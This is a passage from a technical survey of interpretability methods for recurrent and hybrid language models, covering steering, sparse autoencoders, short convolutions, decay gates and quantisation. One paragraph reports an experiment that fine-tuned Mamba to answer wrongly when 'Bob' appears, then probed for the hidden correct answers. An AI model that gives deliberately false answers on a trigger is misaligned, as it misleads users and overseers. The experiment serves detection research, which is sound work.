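Some of these findings may apply only to Mamba-1. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu compared how transformers, state-space models and hybrids learn a task from examples in the prompt. They looked for function vectors, which are activations that represent such a task and can make a model perform it on a new prompt. They found these mainly in self-attention and Mamba layers, and suspect that Mamba-2 learns from examples by some other mechanism. If two successive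 versions of Mamba differ in this way, the 2024 results on facts may not hold for the Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet layers in current hybrids.

### Methods that need only a residual stream

Other transformer methods don't operate on the token-mixing layers, so there was less reason to expect them to fail on recurrent models. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tried three of these methods on Mamba-1 and RWKV, another family of recurrent models.

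The tuned lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. For each layer, researchers train a linear map that converts the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly returned the token the model had just read, because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and score output tokens.

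Steering vectors change a model's behaviour. Paulo and colleagues took pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour and one not, averaged the difference between their residual-stream vectors, and added a multiple of that average while the model ran. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size with similar training data. Several behaviours, including sycophancy, barely changed in either model. The 7-billion-parameter RWKV model responded less than Llama 2, but more predictably as they increased the multiple.

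The third test concerned knowledge that a model has but does not express. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly when "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. A logistic-regression probe recovered the correct answers with a score of 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in the comparison transformer; chance is again 0.5. A detector for telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's scored 0.79 in Mamba and 0.84 in the transformer.

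These results show that recurrent models also build residual streams that simple linear tools can read and steer. They barely constrain theories of how the recurrence works, since the tuned lens, for example, only requires layers that add their output to a running sum. A recurrent state that kept every word and one that kept only the gist could both produce these results.

Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state directly, which worked too. Steering both the state and the residual stream usually had a slightly larger effect than steering only one, but a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state. The layer's equations make this plausible, because a vector added to the stream alters the keys, values and gate signals that later layers compute from it. Part of the effect of residual-stream steering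 on a recurrent model may therefore pass through the state.

### Sparse autoencoders on every layer of Qwen3.5

The most extensive residual-stream resource for hybrids is *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders from the team that develops the Qwen models. It covers every layer of four Qwen3.5 hybrids, with 2, 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters, and three Qwen3 transformers.

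According to Qwen's model card for the 2-billion-parameter hybrid, each SAE takes a residual-stream vector of 2,048 numbers and expresses it with exactly 50 active features from a dictionary of 32,768. The example code collects the vector at the end of the layer, after both the token mixer (the recurrent or attention part) and the feed-forward part have added their outputs.

The SAE receives only the resulting sum. Suppose a feature for legal language becomes active after a recurrent layer. The recurrence may have retrieved it from earlier text, the feed-forward part may have computed it from the current token, or it may have been in the residual stream already. Comparing the features of neighbouring layers doesn't easily show which of these happened, because each layer's SAE has its own dictionary. A researcher could ablate the mixer and see whether the feature disappears, but that requires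 access to the layer's parts, which the SAE doesn't provide. Even then, the SAE would show only what the current query had read from the state. *WriteSAE* (2026) instead trains SAEs on the recurrent state.

Deng and colleagues were mainly interested in practical uses. The table lists those for which they name the model.

| Use of the features | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the output | Qwen3 | Suppressing a Chinese-language feature removed stray Chinese text from an English answer |
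| Detecting toxic text | Qwen3-1.7B and 8B | F1 score above 0.90 on English text (1 is perfect), with no trained classifier |
| Designing safety training data | Qwen3-8B | 77.75% safety accuracy with 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic examples, against 71.75% with 8,000 real ones |
| Preventing unwanted switches to Chinese | Qwen3-1.7B | Share of affected answers fell from 0.81% to 0.22% |
| Preventing endless repetition | Qwen3-1.7B, 8B and 30B | Far less repetition than after ordinary reinforcement learning |

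They also used features to estimate how much two benchmarks overlap. For example, 63% of the features active on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were also active on the harder MATH benchmark, but only 10% of MATH's features were active on GSM8K.

All the models in the table are transformers. Anyone can download the SAEs for Qwen3.5, but *Qwen-Scope* does not demonstrate any of these uses on a hybrid. I expect most of the uses to carry over, because other residual-stream methods worked well on purely recurrent models, but this has not been tested.

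The repetition experiment is an example of what would remain unknown even if they did. Deng and colleagues found features that become much more active as a model gets stuck in a loop. Amplifying these features made Qwen3-8B repeat itself, and suppressing them reduced repetition, so they help cause it. To detect repetition, a model needs some record of what it has already written. In Qwen3, that record can only be the KV cache. A hybrid could use the cache, the recurrent states or both, and the same feature might be active in every case.

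### Turning up one layer of Mamba

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied steering closer to the recurrence in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They started with Mamba-130M, a small Mamba-1 model, and looked for layers that limit its performance. Ablating layer 20 changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 813, compared with 1.0 for each neighbouring layer.

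They then looked for directions in that layer's activations that varied strongly between inputs. They took this variation as a sign of sensitivity to the time step, the quantity that controls how strongly a new token updates Mamba's state. Of 768 candidates, 668 qualified. They set each of these to zero in turn and measured how much next-token accuracy fell, then multiplied the 435 most important by 5 and another 155 by 2. They chose these factors on general text and used them unchanged on the benchmarks. They repeated the procedure to find the right layer in each of seven state-space models. The average gain across these models and six benchmarks was 8.27%.

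One reason for caution about this result is that the intervention amplifies 590 of 768 directions, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow bottleneck. The choice of directions does seem to matter. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, scaling the selected directions gave 72.5% accuracy, while scaling all directions equally gave 61.5%. But the unmodified model also scored 72.5% in that comparison, whereas Sunku Mohan and colleagues elsewhere report a 17.5% improvement on the same benchmark. The comparison therefore shows that the selected directions are safer to amplify than the alternatives, but not that amplifying them improves accuracy.

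When Sunku Mohan and colleagues broke the layer down further, they traced much of the problem to the bias of the time-step projection, which an analysis of the projection matrices alone would have missed. The bias is a fixed number added to the projection's output before that output sets the time step, much like $b$ in Gated DeltaNet's decay formula.

To check the diagnosis, they retrained the model with a modified design called Stable-Mamba, which raised the average on a set of long-context tests from 72.6% to 81.7%. They made seven changes at once, including several parallel timescales for the state and a sparse form of attention, and did not test them separately, so any of them could account for the improvement. The steering result is therefore evidence that performance depends on how strongly this layer's activations contribute, but it doesn't establish that the state was losing information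 there or that the time-step bias was the cause.

### What changes when the attention layers move

Hybrids, unlike Mamba, have attention layers, so researchers can study how the position of those layers affects the rest of the model. This is hard to do with public models because their developers have already fixed the layout. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* (ICML 2026) describes 340-million-parameter hybrids that its research team trained with the attention layers in different positions.

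The team measured whether each model could recall information from its prompt, and trained probes on the residual stream to map the layers and token positions at which that information is readable. The placement of the attention layers determined whether a hybrid could recall at all, although standard language-modelling scores were about the same for every placement. In the hybrids that succeeded, and in models with only full attention, the information appeared abruptly at one depth at the position where the model makes its prediction. The team traced this jump to a few attention heads, both in the small hybrids and in Olmo Hybrid.

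The claim about placement is the strongest here because the team set the placement before training instead of comparing models that differ in many other ways. The claim also matters to developers, who could ship a hybrid with poor recall without noticing if they checked only language-modelling scores.

In the grids for models with only full attention, the information faded from the residual stream in the middle of the text and returned at the prediction position. Some hybrids showed the same pattern, depending on where their attention layer was. In a full-attention model, the information stays in the KV cache until an attention head looks it up. In a hybrid, it could also be in a recurrent state, as "Seattle" was in Wang and Reid's example, and the grid would be blank in either case.

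Attention placement also affects the size of activations in the residual stream. In most transformers, a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token, are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These massive activations tend to occur at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention regardless of their content. A common explanation for sinks is that a head's softmax weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, the head places its weight on a token where it has little effect on the output.

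Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in hybrids rise sharply just before an attention layer and fall again after it. In hybrids with one attention layer in every twelve, the peak within a run of recurrent layers came immediately before the attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases. The spikes merge as attention layers become more common. In a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet hybrid, the activation between two neighbouring spikes averaged 18% of the smaller spike when one layer in twelve was an attention layer, and 78% when one in three was. In a full-attention model, the values stay high through most of the network.

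The same pattern appears in 12 public models, including Qwen3.5 and hybrids with Mamba-2 layers. Su and colleagues also trained small hybrids from scratch and found that the spike moved when they moved the attention layer. Adding an output gate to the attention layers made the spikes much smaller but did not remove them. *Qwen-Scope* reports that the extreme-norm vectors its team discarded before training SAEs came up most often in two of the Qwen3 transformers, especially at the first token. Qwen3.5 has output gates in its attention layers, which may help explain this.

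In one hybrid that Su and colleagues studied, layer 11 wrote a large value, or spike, at one coordinate of a token's residual stream. The next layer, an attention layer, used that token as a sink and then added a value of opposite sign that mostly cancelled the spike. So a recurrent layer's block can prepare the input of the attention layer above it. This does not seem to depend on how the recurrence works, since the spikes appear with five different update rules, from fixed decay to the gated delta rule. When the sink is the first token, recurrent memory can't help write the spike, because every recurrent state is still empty before that token.

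Removing the spikes greatly reduces performance. Su and colleagues took six Gated DeltaNet hybrids and set the four largest coordinates of the first token's vector to zero at the input of each attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 66.8% on a test of physical common sense, but from 36.9% to 4.3% on the hardest test of finding a hidden item in a long text. In the two models where they zeroed four random coordinates instead, scores stayed close to normal.

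The deletion affects the recurrent layers as well as attention, because the altered vector continues up the residual stream and later recurrent layers compute their keys, values and gates for that token from it. The damage to retrieval therefore can't be attributed to attention alone. In another experiment, Su and colleagues kept the spikes high between attention layers and raised average accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3% to 37.1% without retraining. They suggest that this makes the hybrid behave more like a transformer. But it also changes what the recurrent layers in between write into their states at the first token, and we can't tell from the accuracy scores which of the two effects helped.

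## The short convolution

Between its projections and its state, a recurrent layer runs the raw queries, keys and values through the short convolution. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a comparison of token-mixing layers in tiny language models, gives the version in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. If $p_{t,j}$ is the projection's output at position $t$ in channel $j$, the convolution returns

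$$c_{t,j} = \mathrm{SiLU}\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} a_{j,i}\; p_{t-w+1+i,\,j}\Big)$$

The width $w$ is normally 4, and each channel has its own four weights. The last weight, $a_{j,3}$, multiplies the current token's number, $a_{j,2}$ multiplies the previous token's, and so on. Numbers from before the start of the document count as zero.

If a key channel has the weights (0, 0, 1, 0), it passes on the previous token's number instead of the current token's. If all key channels do this, the head writes the current token's value under the previous token's key, as in the convolution row of the two-token example. Filters can also blend several tokens, and each channel can have its own blend.

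But a filter can't choose tokens by their content. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026), which replaces the convolution with a small sliding-window attention, compares "Yesterday Alice thanked Bob" with "Alice warmly thanked Bob". At "Bob", "Alice" is two words back in the first sentence and three in the second, so the filter weights it differently even though Alice does the thanking in both. This limits the model but helps researchers, because the filter weights are the same for every text and can be read without running the model.

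### Binding a value to the token before it

In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that has read "Anna Oslo" and later reads "Anna" again. It should predict "Oslo", but the query comes from "Anna" and the word to copy is one position after the first "Anna". A transformer usually needs two attention layers for this. A head in the first layer copies information about "Anna" to the position of "Oslo". An induction head in the second can then match the later "Anna" with the key at that position and copy "Oslo".

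A recurrent layer can do both steps by itself. Suppose its key filters shift by one token, while its query and value filters keep the current token. At "Oslo", a simple linear-attention head then adds $v_{\text{Oslo}}\, k_{\text{Anna}}^\top$ to its state. When "Anna" comes up again, its query matches $k_{\text{Anna}}$ and the state returns the value for "Oslo". *DeltaNet Explained (Part III)*, a post accompanying the DeltaNet paper, suggests that short convolutions work for this reason and calls them a "shortcut" to induction heads within a single layer.

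### Copied values and shifted keys

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trained models find this solution. The model reads a list of key-value pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", then some of those keys mixed with random filler, and must give the matching value for each key that reappears.

They first built a solution by hand, in a single Mamba layer without decay, gates or nonlinearities. The input projection makes two copies of each token's vector. The convolution leaves one copy alone and shifts the other, so the state receives the pair $(x_{t-1}, x_t)$. The layer takes its key from the first half and its query and value from the second, which gives

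$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau\, \langle x_{\tau-1},\, x_t \rangle$$

If different tokens have perpendicular vectors, every term vanishes except the one whose preceding token equals the query.

They couldn't look for these exact weights in a trained model, because rotating the output of one matrix and undoing the rotation in the next doesn't change the model's behaviour. Instead they multiplied the matrices, including the filters, into two products that such rotations don't affect. One product shows which stored tokens a query matches, and the other shows which tokens the layer returns. In trained linear models, the query matched only the token before each stored position, and the layer returned only the token at that position. So the convolution had learned to copy values and shift keys. The learned blocks were more complicated than the identity matrices in the hand-built version but were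 in the predicted places.

An ablation by Koren and colleagues supports this. With 16 pairs in the prompt, a one-layer Mamba had an accuracy of 1.00. It kept that score as they removed the decay, the gate and the activation function, and then cut the filter's width from four to two. At width one, which effectively removes the convolution, accuracy fell to 0.06, about what guessing among the 16 values would give. Without decay or a convolution, the state is a plain sum over tokens and contains no information about which ones were neighbours, so poor training can't explain the failure.

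Koren and colleagues argue that Mamba copes with vocabularies much larger than its state by learning something like a hash table. It compresses the tokens into vectors that are only nearly perpendicular and accepts some interference between them. The resulting state looks like noise, but multiplying it by matrices that they computed from the model's own weights, filters included, recovered a readable table of keys and values. Their theory predicts the probability of correct recall:

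$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{N D}{a N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $D$ the embedding dimension, $N$ the state size per channel, $N_f$ the number of pairs and $V$ the vocabulary size. The constant $a$ is 1 for prompts with one query and about 1.25 for prompts with several. With 16 pairs, 1,024 tokens in the vocabulary, $D = 64$ and one query, the formula predicts 44% accuracy at $N = 4$, 81% at $N = 8$ and over 99% at $N = 32$. Trained linear models closely matched the formula's predictions, and full Mamba models did too once the team halved $a$ to fit them. Adding layers helped as much as a proportional increase in state size.

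When a key appeared several times with different values and the task was to recall the latest, one-layer models did no better than guessing among that key's values. Two-layer models could solve it, apparently because the first layer reads the old value and the second writes the difference between old and new. The delta rule makes this correction within one layer, so Gated DeltaNet may not need a second, but Koren and colleagues leave DeltaNet to future work. They report the best of several training runs because they wanted to know what a model can store, not how reliably it learns to.

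Trained filters don't always shift by exactly one token. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar task by corrupting a key in the prompt and restoring the original activations at one position at a time. In transformers, restoring the activations at the value repaired the answer, as the two-layer account predicts. In Mamba, restoring the convolution's output showed that nine of the ten models that had learned the task to some degree moved the information about the key to the *next* key, two tokens later. The other model moved it to the value. A filter of width four at the next key covers both the old key and its value, so the layer can still bind them there.

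### Names that move one position in Mamba-370M

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found a shift in Mamba-370M, a purely recurrent 48-layer Mamba-1 model trained on ordinary text. In one prompt, three friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office. In the second sentence, Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the text ends before the recipient's name. The right answer is "Lucas", and the model got about 96% of such prompts right.

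Several tests suggested that layer 39 was a bottleneck. In one, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso fed the convolutions in every layer input from a prompt with a different name, which stopped the layers from passing the right names between positions. They then restored the layers one at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy returned to about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first layer they restored.

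They next compared what each token added to layer 39's state with the state at later positions. The contributions that lasted came one token after each name, for example at the comma after "Isaac". Either an earlier layer had moved the names by one token, or layer 39's own convolution did. To find out which, they separately replaced the input to each of the convolution filter's four weights with values from the prompt with the changed name. Replacing the input to the previous token's weight had the large effect, at the position just after the name, so the convolution shifts the names.

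This also let them change the model's answer. For each name, they averaged the vectors that enter the state one position after it. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the preferred answer in more than 95% of cases, even though they didn't change the vector at the name's own position. The averages for the first three names in a prompt were interchangeable, but those for the repeated names in the second sentence were much less compatible with them. The convolution reaches back only two tokens, because its weight for the oldest token is always zero in this model, probably due to a bug in the training code. That is too short a span to identify a name as repeated, so some earlier layer must add this information.

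Replacing layer 39's state at any position from the one after the changed name to the end of the prompt affected the answer, but the layer's output mattered almost only at the last token. In a reduced circuit found by an automatic search, cutting the layer's outgoing connections at all other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. So for most of the prompt, the state held names before the task needed them in the residual stream.

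The evidence for the shift is strong because the rewriting experiment and a separate automatic search inside the layers both support it. But it comes from one small model, four similar templates and single-token names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the shift happens. The binding account doesn't obviously explain it, since there is little reason to store a comma under the key "Isaac".

### How much do hybrids depend on the convolution?

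Cheng and colleagues trained hybrids with DeltaNet layers on web text, then removed parts of the convolution. They disabled the filter's access to past tokens around the word to be recalled ("Oslo" in the example) and measured the margin by which the model preferred the right word to a distractor.

| Change to the filters | Margin, 79M model | Margin, 318M model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.54 | 2.22 |
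| No past tokens for queries, keys or values | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| No past tokens for queries | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| No past tokens for values | 2.20 | 2.44 |
| Only the current and previous token | 2.77 | 2.06 |

Recall therefore depended on the previous token, but not on older ones. It also depended on the query filter, which is surprising given the shifted keys in Koren and colleagues' models. A likely reason is that the next attention layer does the long-range lookup in these hybrids, so the recurrent layer only has to bring "Anna" to the position of "Oslo". A shifted query can do this by reading out what was just written to the state at "Anna". None of these tests disables the key filter alone, and they use one trained model of each size.

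Training a model without the convolution does less damage than removing it afterwards. In *DeltaNet Explained (Part III)*, a purely recurrent DeltaNet with 340 million parameters scored 22.7 on retrieval tasks with the convolution and 18.6 when trained without it. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 28.24 to 29.08. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Gated DeltaNet relies on its convolution less than Mamba-2 does, and similar mixing layers outside the recurrent layer can replace the convolution. Arora and colleagues found that Mamba without convolutions failed at simple recall but used two-layer induction, as a transformer would, to reach 93.4% on a task where keys and values are not always adjacent.

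Some of the loss in such comparisons may also come from training. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) cites a result by Okpekpe and Orvieto that better learning rates recover much of Mamba's recall without the convolution. This weakens the claim that recurrent models need a convolution to recall, but it doesn't affect Cheng and colleagues' result, because a model that has learned to use its convolution can still fail when the convolution is removed.

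### Handing the convolution's history to another model

While generating text, a model has to store recent projection outputs for the convolution, separately from the recurrent state. Cai and colleagues had to handle these stored outputs because they wanted one Qwen3.5 model to continue a text where another left off without reprocessing it. In each recurrent layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, the convolution's history covers four positions and 8,192 channels, or 32,768 numbers, compared with 524,288 in the recurrent state.

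Their method converts the KV cache, the recurrent states and the convolution histories with separate linear maps. The map for the histories converts each of the four positions separately, which preserves their order. They then tuned the maps for the cache and the states to bring the receiving model's predictions closer to those it would make after reading the text itself. Across five benchmarks, the 27-billion-parameter model kept an average of 89.9% of its normal score when it took over from the 4-billion model, and 94.1% when it took over from the 9-billion one. At 16,000 tokens, the handover took about 0.4 seconds, compared with almost 9 seconds for rereading the text.

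Cai and colleagues tested which store mattered most, using an auxiliary version of the 4-to-27-billion handover. They replaced some of the converted stores with the ones the larger model would have computed itself. The table gives the KL divergence from the larger model's normal predictions over 18 documents.

| Stores replaced with the correct ones | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.593 |
| Convolution histories | 0.618 |
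| KV cache | 0.335 |
| Recurrent states | 0.101 |
| KV cache and recurrent states | 0.017 |

Correct convolution histories didn't help at all. The convolution may still be important, because this test changes only the filters' input from before the handover, and new tokens displace that within three steps. The filters still run in every row. The converted histories may also have been good enough already.

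A wrong history can still do lasting damage. When Cai and colleagues zeroed the history in the 9-billion-parameter model, restoring both it and the state did not fully repair the predictions, because the KV cache still held keys and values from the disturbed steps. Once they restored the cache as well, the predictions matched the undisturbed run exactly.

### What to record

To include the convolution, a researcher can record the queries, keys and values after the filter, SiLU and rescaling, or compute them from the raw projection outputs and the filter weights. If the recording starts in the middle of a text, computing them also requires the earlier projection outputs that the filter uses.

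The effect of an intervention also depends on whether it comes before or after the filter. With a filter of width four, changing a raw key at one token changes the filtered keys at that token and the next three, but changing a filtered key directly affects only one write. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could distinguish the two explanations of the shifted names only because they intervened on the filter's weights one at a time.

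Probes also have to account for the convolution's shift. In Mamba-370M, layer 39 writes "Isaac" at the comma after the name, so a probe of what it writes at "Isaac" itself would be one position too early. The raw projections at the comma wouldn't reveal the shift either, because the name reaches that position only through the convolution.

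## Decay and write gates

Once the convolution has produced a key and a value, the gates set how strongly the head writes them and how long they last. With the parameters under the names they usually have in code, Gated DeltaNet's two gates are

$$\alpha_t = \exp\!\big(-e^{A_{\log}}\,\mathrm{softplus}(W_a x_t + \mathrm{dt\_bias})\big), \qquad \beta_t = \sigma(W_b x_t)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $W_a$ and $W_b$ are projections, and $A_{\log}$ and dt_bias are the same two numbers per head as $A$ and $b$ in the earlier formula.

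In each recurrent layer of Qwen3.8-27B, $W_a$ has 245,760 weights, while $A_{\log}$ and dt_bias have 96 in total. A survey of projection matrices includes $W_a$ but leaves out $A_{\log}$ and dt_bias.

Those 96 numbers matter a great deal. Li, Lou and Li (2026), in *GateSight*, computed how long each of the model's 2,304 recurrent heads would keep its content if $W_a x_t$ were always zero. Each head then has a fixed half-life, the number of tokens after which half of the old content remains:

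$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{e^{A_{\log}}\,\mathrm{softplus}(\mathrm{dt\_bias})}$$

Ranking the heads by this formula gave nearly the same order as ranking them by half-lives measured on real documents (rank correlation 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). *DASC* (2026) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between decay computed from weights and observed decay in three other hybrids. So the parameters outside the projections largely determine which heads have long memories, though the length of those memories still depends on the text.

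### From a decay factor to a memory length

If $\alpha$ is constant, a fraction $\alpha^n$ of the old content remains after $n$ tokens, and the half-life is $\ln 0.5 / \ln \alpha$. Researchers also report the time to fall to $1/e$ (about 37%), which is roughly $1/(1-\alpha)$, or the time to fall to $e^{-10}$ (about 0.005%), so their figures need converting before they can be compared.

| Constant $\alpha$ | Tokens to one half | Tokens to $1/e$ | Tokens to $e^{-10}$ |
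|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 95 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 99 | 995 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 9,995 |

Real decay factors vary, and how much of something written at token $i$ remains at token $t$ depends on the product $\alpha_{i+1}\alpha_{i+2}\cdots\alpha_t$. Averaging the factors can be badly misleading. Suppose a head has $\alpha = 0.999$ at 99 tokens and 0.01 at one token, perhaps a paragraph break. The average is 0.989, which would leave about a third of the old content after 100 tokens, but the actual product leaves less than 1%. The head loses nearly everything it wrote before the break and keeps nearly everything it wrote afterwards. Averaging the logarithms instead gives the right total for the whole stretch, but still doesn't show where the loss happened.

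The product takes little compute to find for every pair of tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues note that in Mamba-2 it equals $\gamma_t/\gamma_i$, where $\gamma_t$ is the running product of $\alpha$ from the start of the text, so one running sum of $\log \alpha$ per head is enough. The same product is a factor in any formula for how much one write changes the model's later output scores.

Li and colleagues calculated each head's half-life from the average of $\log \alpha$ over each document. The median head in Qwen3.8-27B had a half-life of about 24 tokens, but every layer had some heads with half-lives of only a handful of tokens and others with half-lives of hundreds or thousands. They counted 293 heads with a half-life of at least 1,000 tokens. The ranking of heads by half-life hardly changed between documents, with rank correlations of 0.99 or more.

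Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashQLA*, multiplied the actual decay factors over texts of 32,000 tokens to find computations they could skip. The product fell to $e^{-10}$ within 8,000 tokens for 66.9% of heads in Qwen3.8-27B and 80.7% in the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. At constant decay, reaching $e^{-10}$ in 8,000 tokens means a half-life of about 550 tokens, so a third of the smaller model's heads would have a longer half-life than that. This is a larger share than I would expect from Li and colleagues' figures, but Li and colleagues' documents were only about 1,000 tokens long, which may explain some of the difference. Lin and colleagues also found that each head had a characteristic range but that its exact window depended on the input, so their software recomputes the window for each text.

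Training can produce such a spread without anyone designing it. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model with 15 memory heads that all use the same update rule. After training, memory in six of the heads decayed to $1/e$ of its initial strength within one to three tokens, while the other nine took between 5 and 322 tokens.

How strongly a head writes is also mostly a fixed trait of the head. Li and colleagues multiplied the write gate by the length of the value vector and found that the head explained 72% of the variance in the logarithm of this quantity, and the token 10%. Heads with long memories tended to write less. The variation between tokens is still informative, since tokens that these heads wrote strongly tended to have cached keys and values that mattered more to later attention layers, with a rank correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.10 for all heads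 together.

### Removal under later keys

In Mamba-2, the product of the decay factors is exactly the fraction of an old write that remains. In Gated DeltaNet it is only an upper limit, because later tokens also remove content. *DAMI* (2026), a method for setting heads' timescales, treats the product as an envelope that does not include interference from later inputs.

A rough calculation suggests that removal can matter as much as decay. With no decay, a constant write gate of 0.447, and later keys that point in random directions in 128 dimensions, each token reduces the squared size of an old write by about 0.54% on average. The write then shrinks to $1/e$ of its original size after about 370 tokens. Real keys are not random, so some writes will fade much faster than this and others much more slowly.

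In *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization*, Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026) measured an average write gate of 0.447 in Qwen3.8-27B. They also tested how fast the state loses stored content. In five layers, they changed the state by 1% at token 1,024 and compared it with an undisturbed copy that received the same later inputs. Because the update is linear in the state, the disturbance fades in the same way as stored content. It fell to $1/e$ of its initial size within 80 to 1,382 tokens, depending on the layer, and to a tenth within about 2,200 to 2,900. The average of $1/(1-\alpha)$ in the same layers ranged from 1,895 to 61,659 tokens.

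Kozyrev and Maiboroda attribute the gap to removal by key. I think this is partly right, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The average $\alpha$ was 0.862, which corresponds to a half-life of less than five tokens, so the long average horizons must come from a minority of values very close to 1. Most of the state could fade quickly through decay alone. They did not repeat the test with the removal term switched off, which would separate the two causes.

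### How precise the gates have to be

Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Developers who made early 4-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B kept the gate projections in 16 bits because they expected errors in a recurrence to build up over thousands of tokens. Kozyrev and Maiboroda instead converted all 496 of the model's projection matrices, and the activations that enter them, to 4 bits. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 85.6 to 85.1, which is within the noise. Perplexity rose from 6.95 to 7.67 at 4,000 tokens.

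To find out which projections were sensitive, they replayed recorded inputs through single recurrent layers, each time quantizing only one projection or one group of projections to 4 bits.

| Projection in 4 bits | Error in its own output | Error in the state | Error in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay gate | 11.0% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Write gate | 8.5% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Queries, keys and values | 10.6% | 12.1% | 10.4% |
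| Output gate | 8.3% | 0% | 9.9% |
| Output projection | 12.7% | 0% | 12.7% |

The gate projections were the least sensitive, although developers had protected them most carefully. Errors didn't build up over the sequence. With every projection in 4 bits, the state error was 13.0% at token 256 and 12.3% at token 32,768.

The decay factor $\alpha$ needs far more precision than the projection that feeds it. When Kozyrev and Maiboroda added random errors of 0.1% directly to $\alpha$, the state error reached 22%. Errors of 1% in $\beta$ caused a state error of only 0.4%, since later writes correct a write that was slightly too strong or weak.

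The difference comes from how close $\alpha$ is to 1. In a head with $\alpha = 0.9999$, content lasts about 10,000 tokens. Lowering $\alpha$ by 0.1% cuts this to about 900. Rounding the projection to 4 bits cuts it only to about 9,300, because softplus and the exponential compress the error, so that $1-\alpha$ typically changes by 7.5%. Decay factors are better stored as $\log \alpha$, because in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, every $\alpha$ above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. A head that halves its content every 700 tokens would then appear to keep it forever.

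Kozyrev and Maiboroda left $A_{\log}$, dt_bias and the convolution filters in 16 bits. Their experiment shows that $W_a$ tolerates coarse rounding, but it doesn't test rounding of $A_{\log}$ and dt_bias, the two numbers per head that set most of the head's timescale. They used only one model, with retrieval tests up to 64,000 tokens. Its 16 attention layers may have made up for some damage to the recurrent layers.

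A bug they found shows that a single score can be misleading when gates are faulty. The software that ran their model merged the two gate projections into one multiplication and applied the same scale to both, although the correct scales differed by a factor of 2.75. The faulty model scored 80.8 on a mathematics competition, compared with 86.7 after the repair. But its perplexity at 32,000 tokens was 6.86, far better than the original model's 10.35. They suggest that the broken decay gate made the state retain everything, which happened to help on Wikipedia text. The bug also affected the query, key and value projections, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

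### The state sink in Mamba-2

Mamba researchers call the softplus term in the decay formula the step size, $\Delta_t$. In Mamba it acts as both the decay gate and the write gate, so a larger step shrinks the old state more and writes the new token more strongly. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied the state sink, the tendency of the step size to be unusually large at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. The name comes from attention sinks, but the cause must be different, because a large step at one token doesn't make the steps at other tokens smaller.

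They examined purely recurrent models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In Mamba-1 they compared channels, and in Mamba-2 they compared heads, because each channel or head has its own step size.

Before running their main experiments, Jiang and Zhang registered several predictions, including that step sizes would cluster around a low value and a high one. This held in 87% to 100% of the combinations of layer and token type they checked, using their criterion that three of four statistical tests agree. When all four tests had to agree, the share fell to 42% in the largest Mamba-2 model.

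They also expected a correlation below −0.3 between how often a unit takes large steps and how long it keeps old content. The correlation was −0.44 in the two larger Mamba-2 models and −0.28 in the smallest, just short of the prediction. Mamba-1 channels showed no such relationship (−0.02 to 0.20).

Their third prediction failed everywhere. They had expected at least three of four other sink measures to pick out many of the same units as their own, with an overlap above 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The actual overlaps were between 0.07 and 0.15, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Which units belong to "the state sink" therefore depends heavily on the measure.

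#### Why two different sets of heads passed the same test

Jiang and Zhang then tested whether the heads they had found affect the model's predictions. Set A contained the start specialists, the heads whose step size rises at the opening marker but not at newlines, punctuation or ordinary words. They silenced the output of these heads in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted newlines and the first eight tokens of a text. For comparison, they silenced random sets of the same size.

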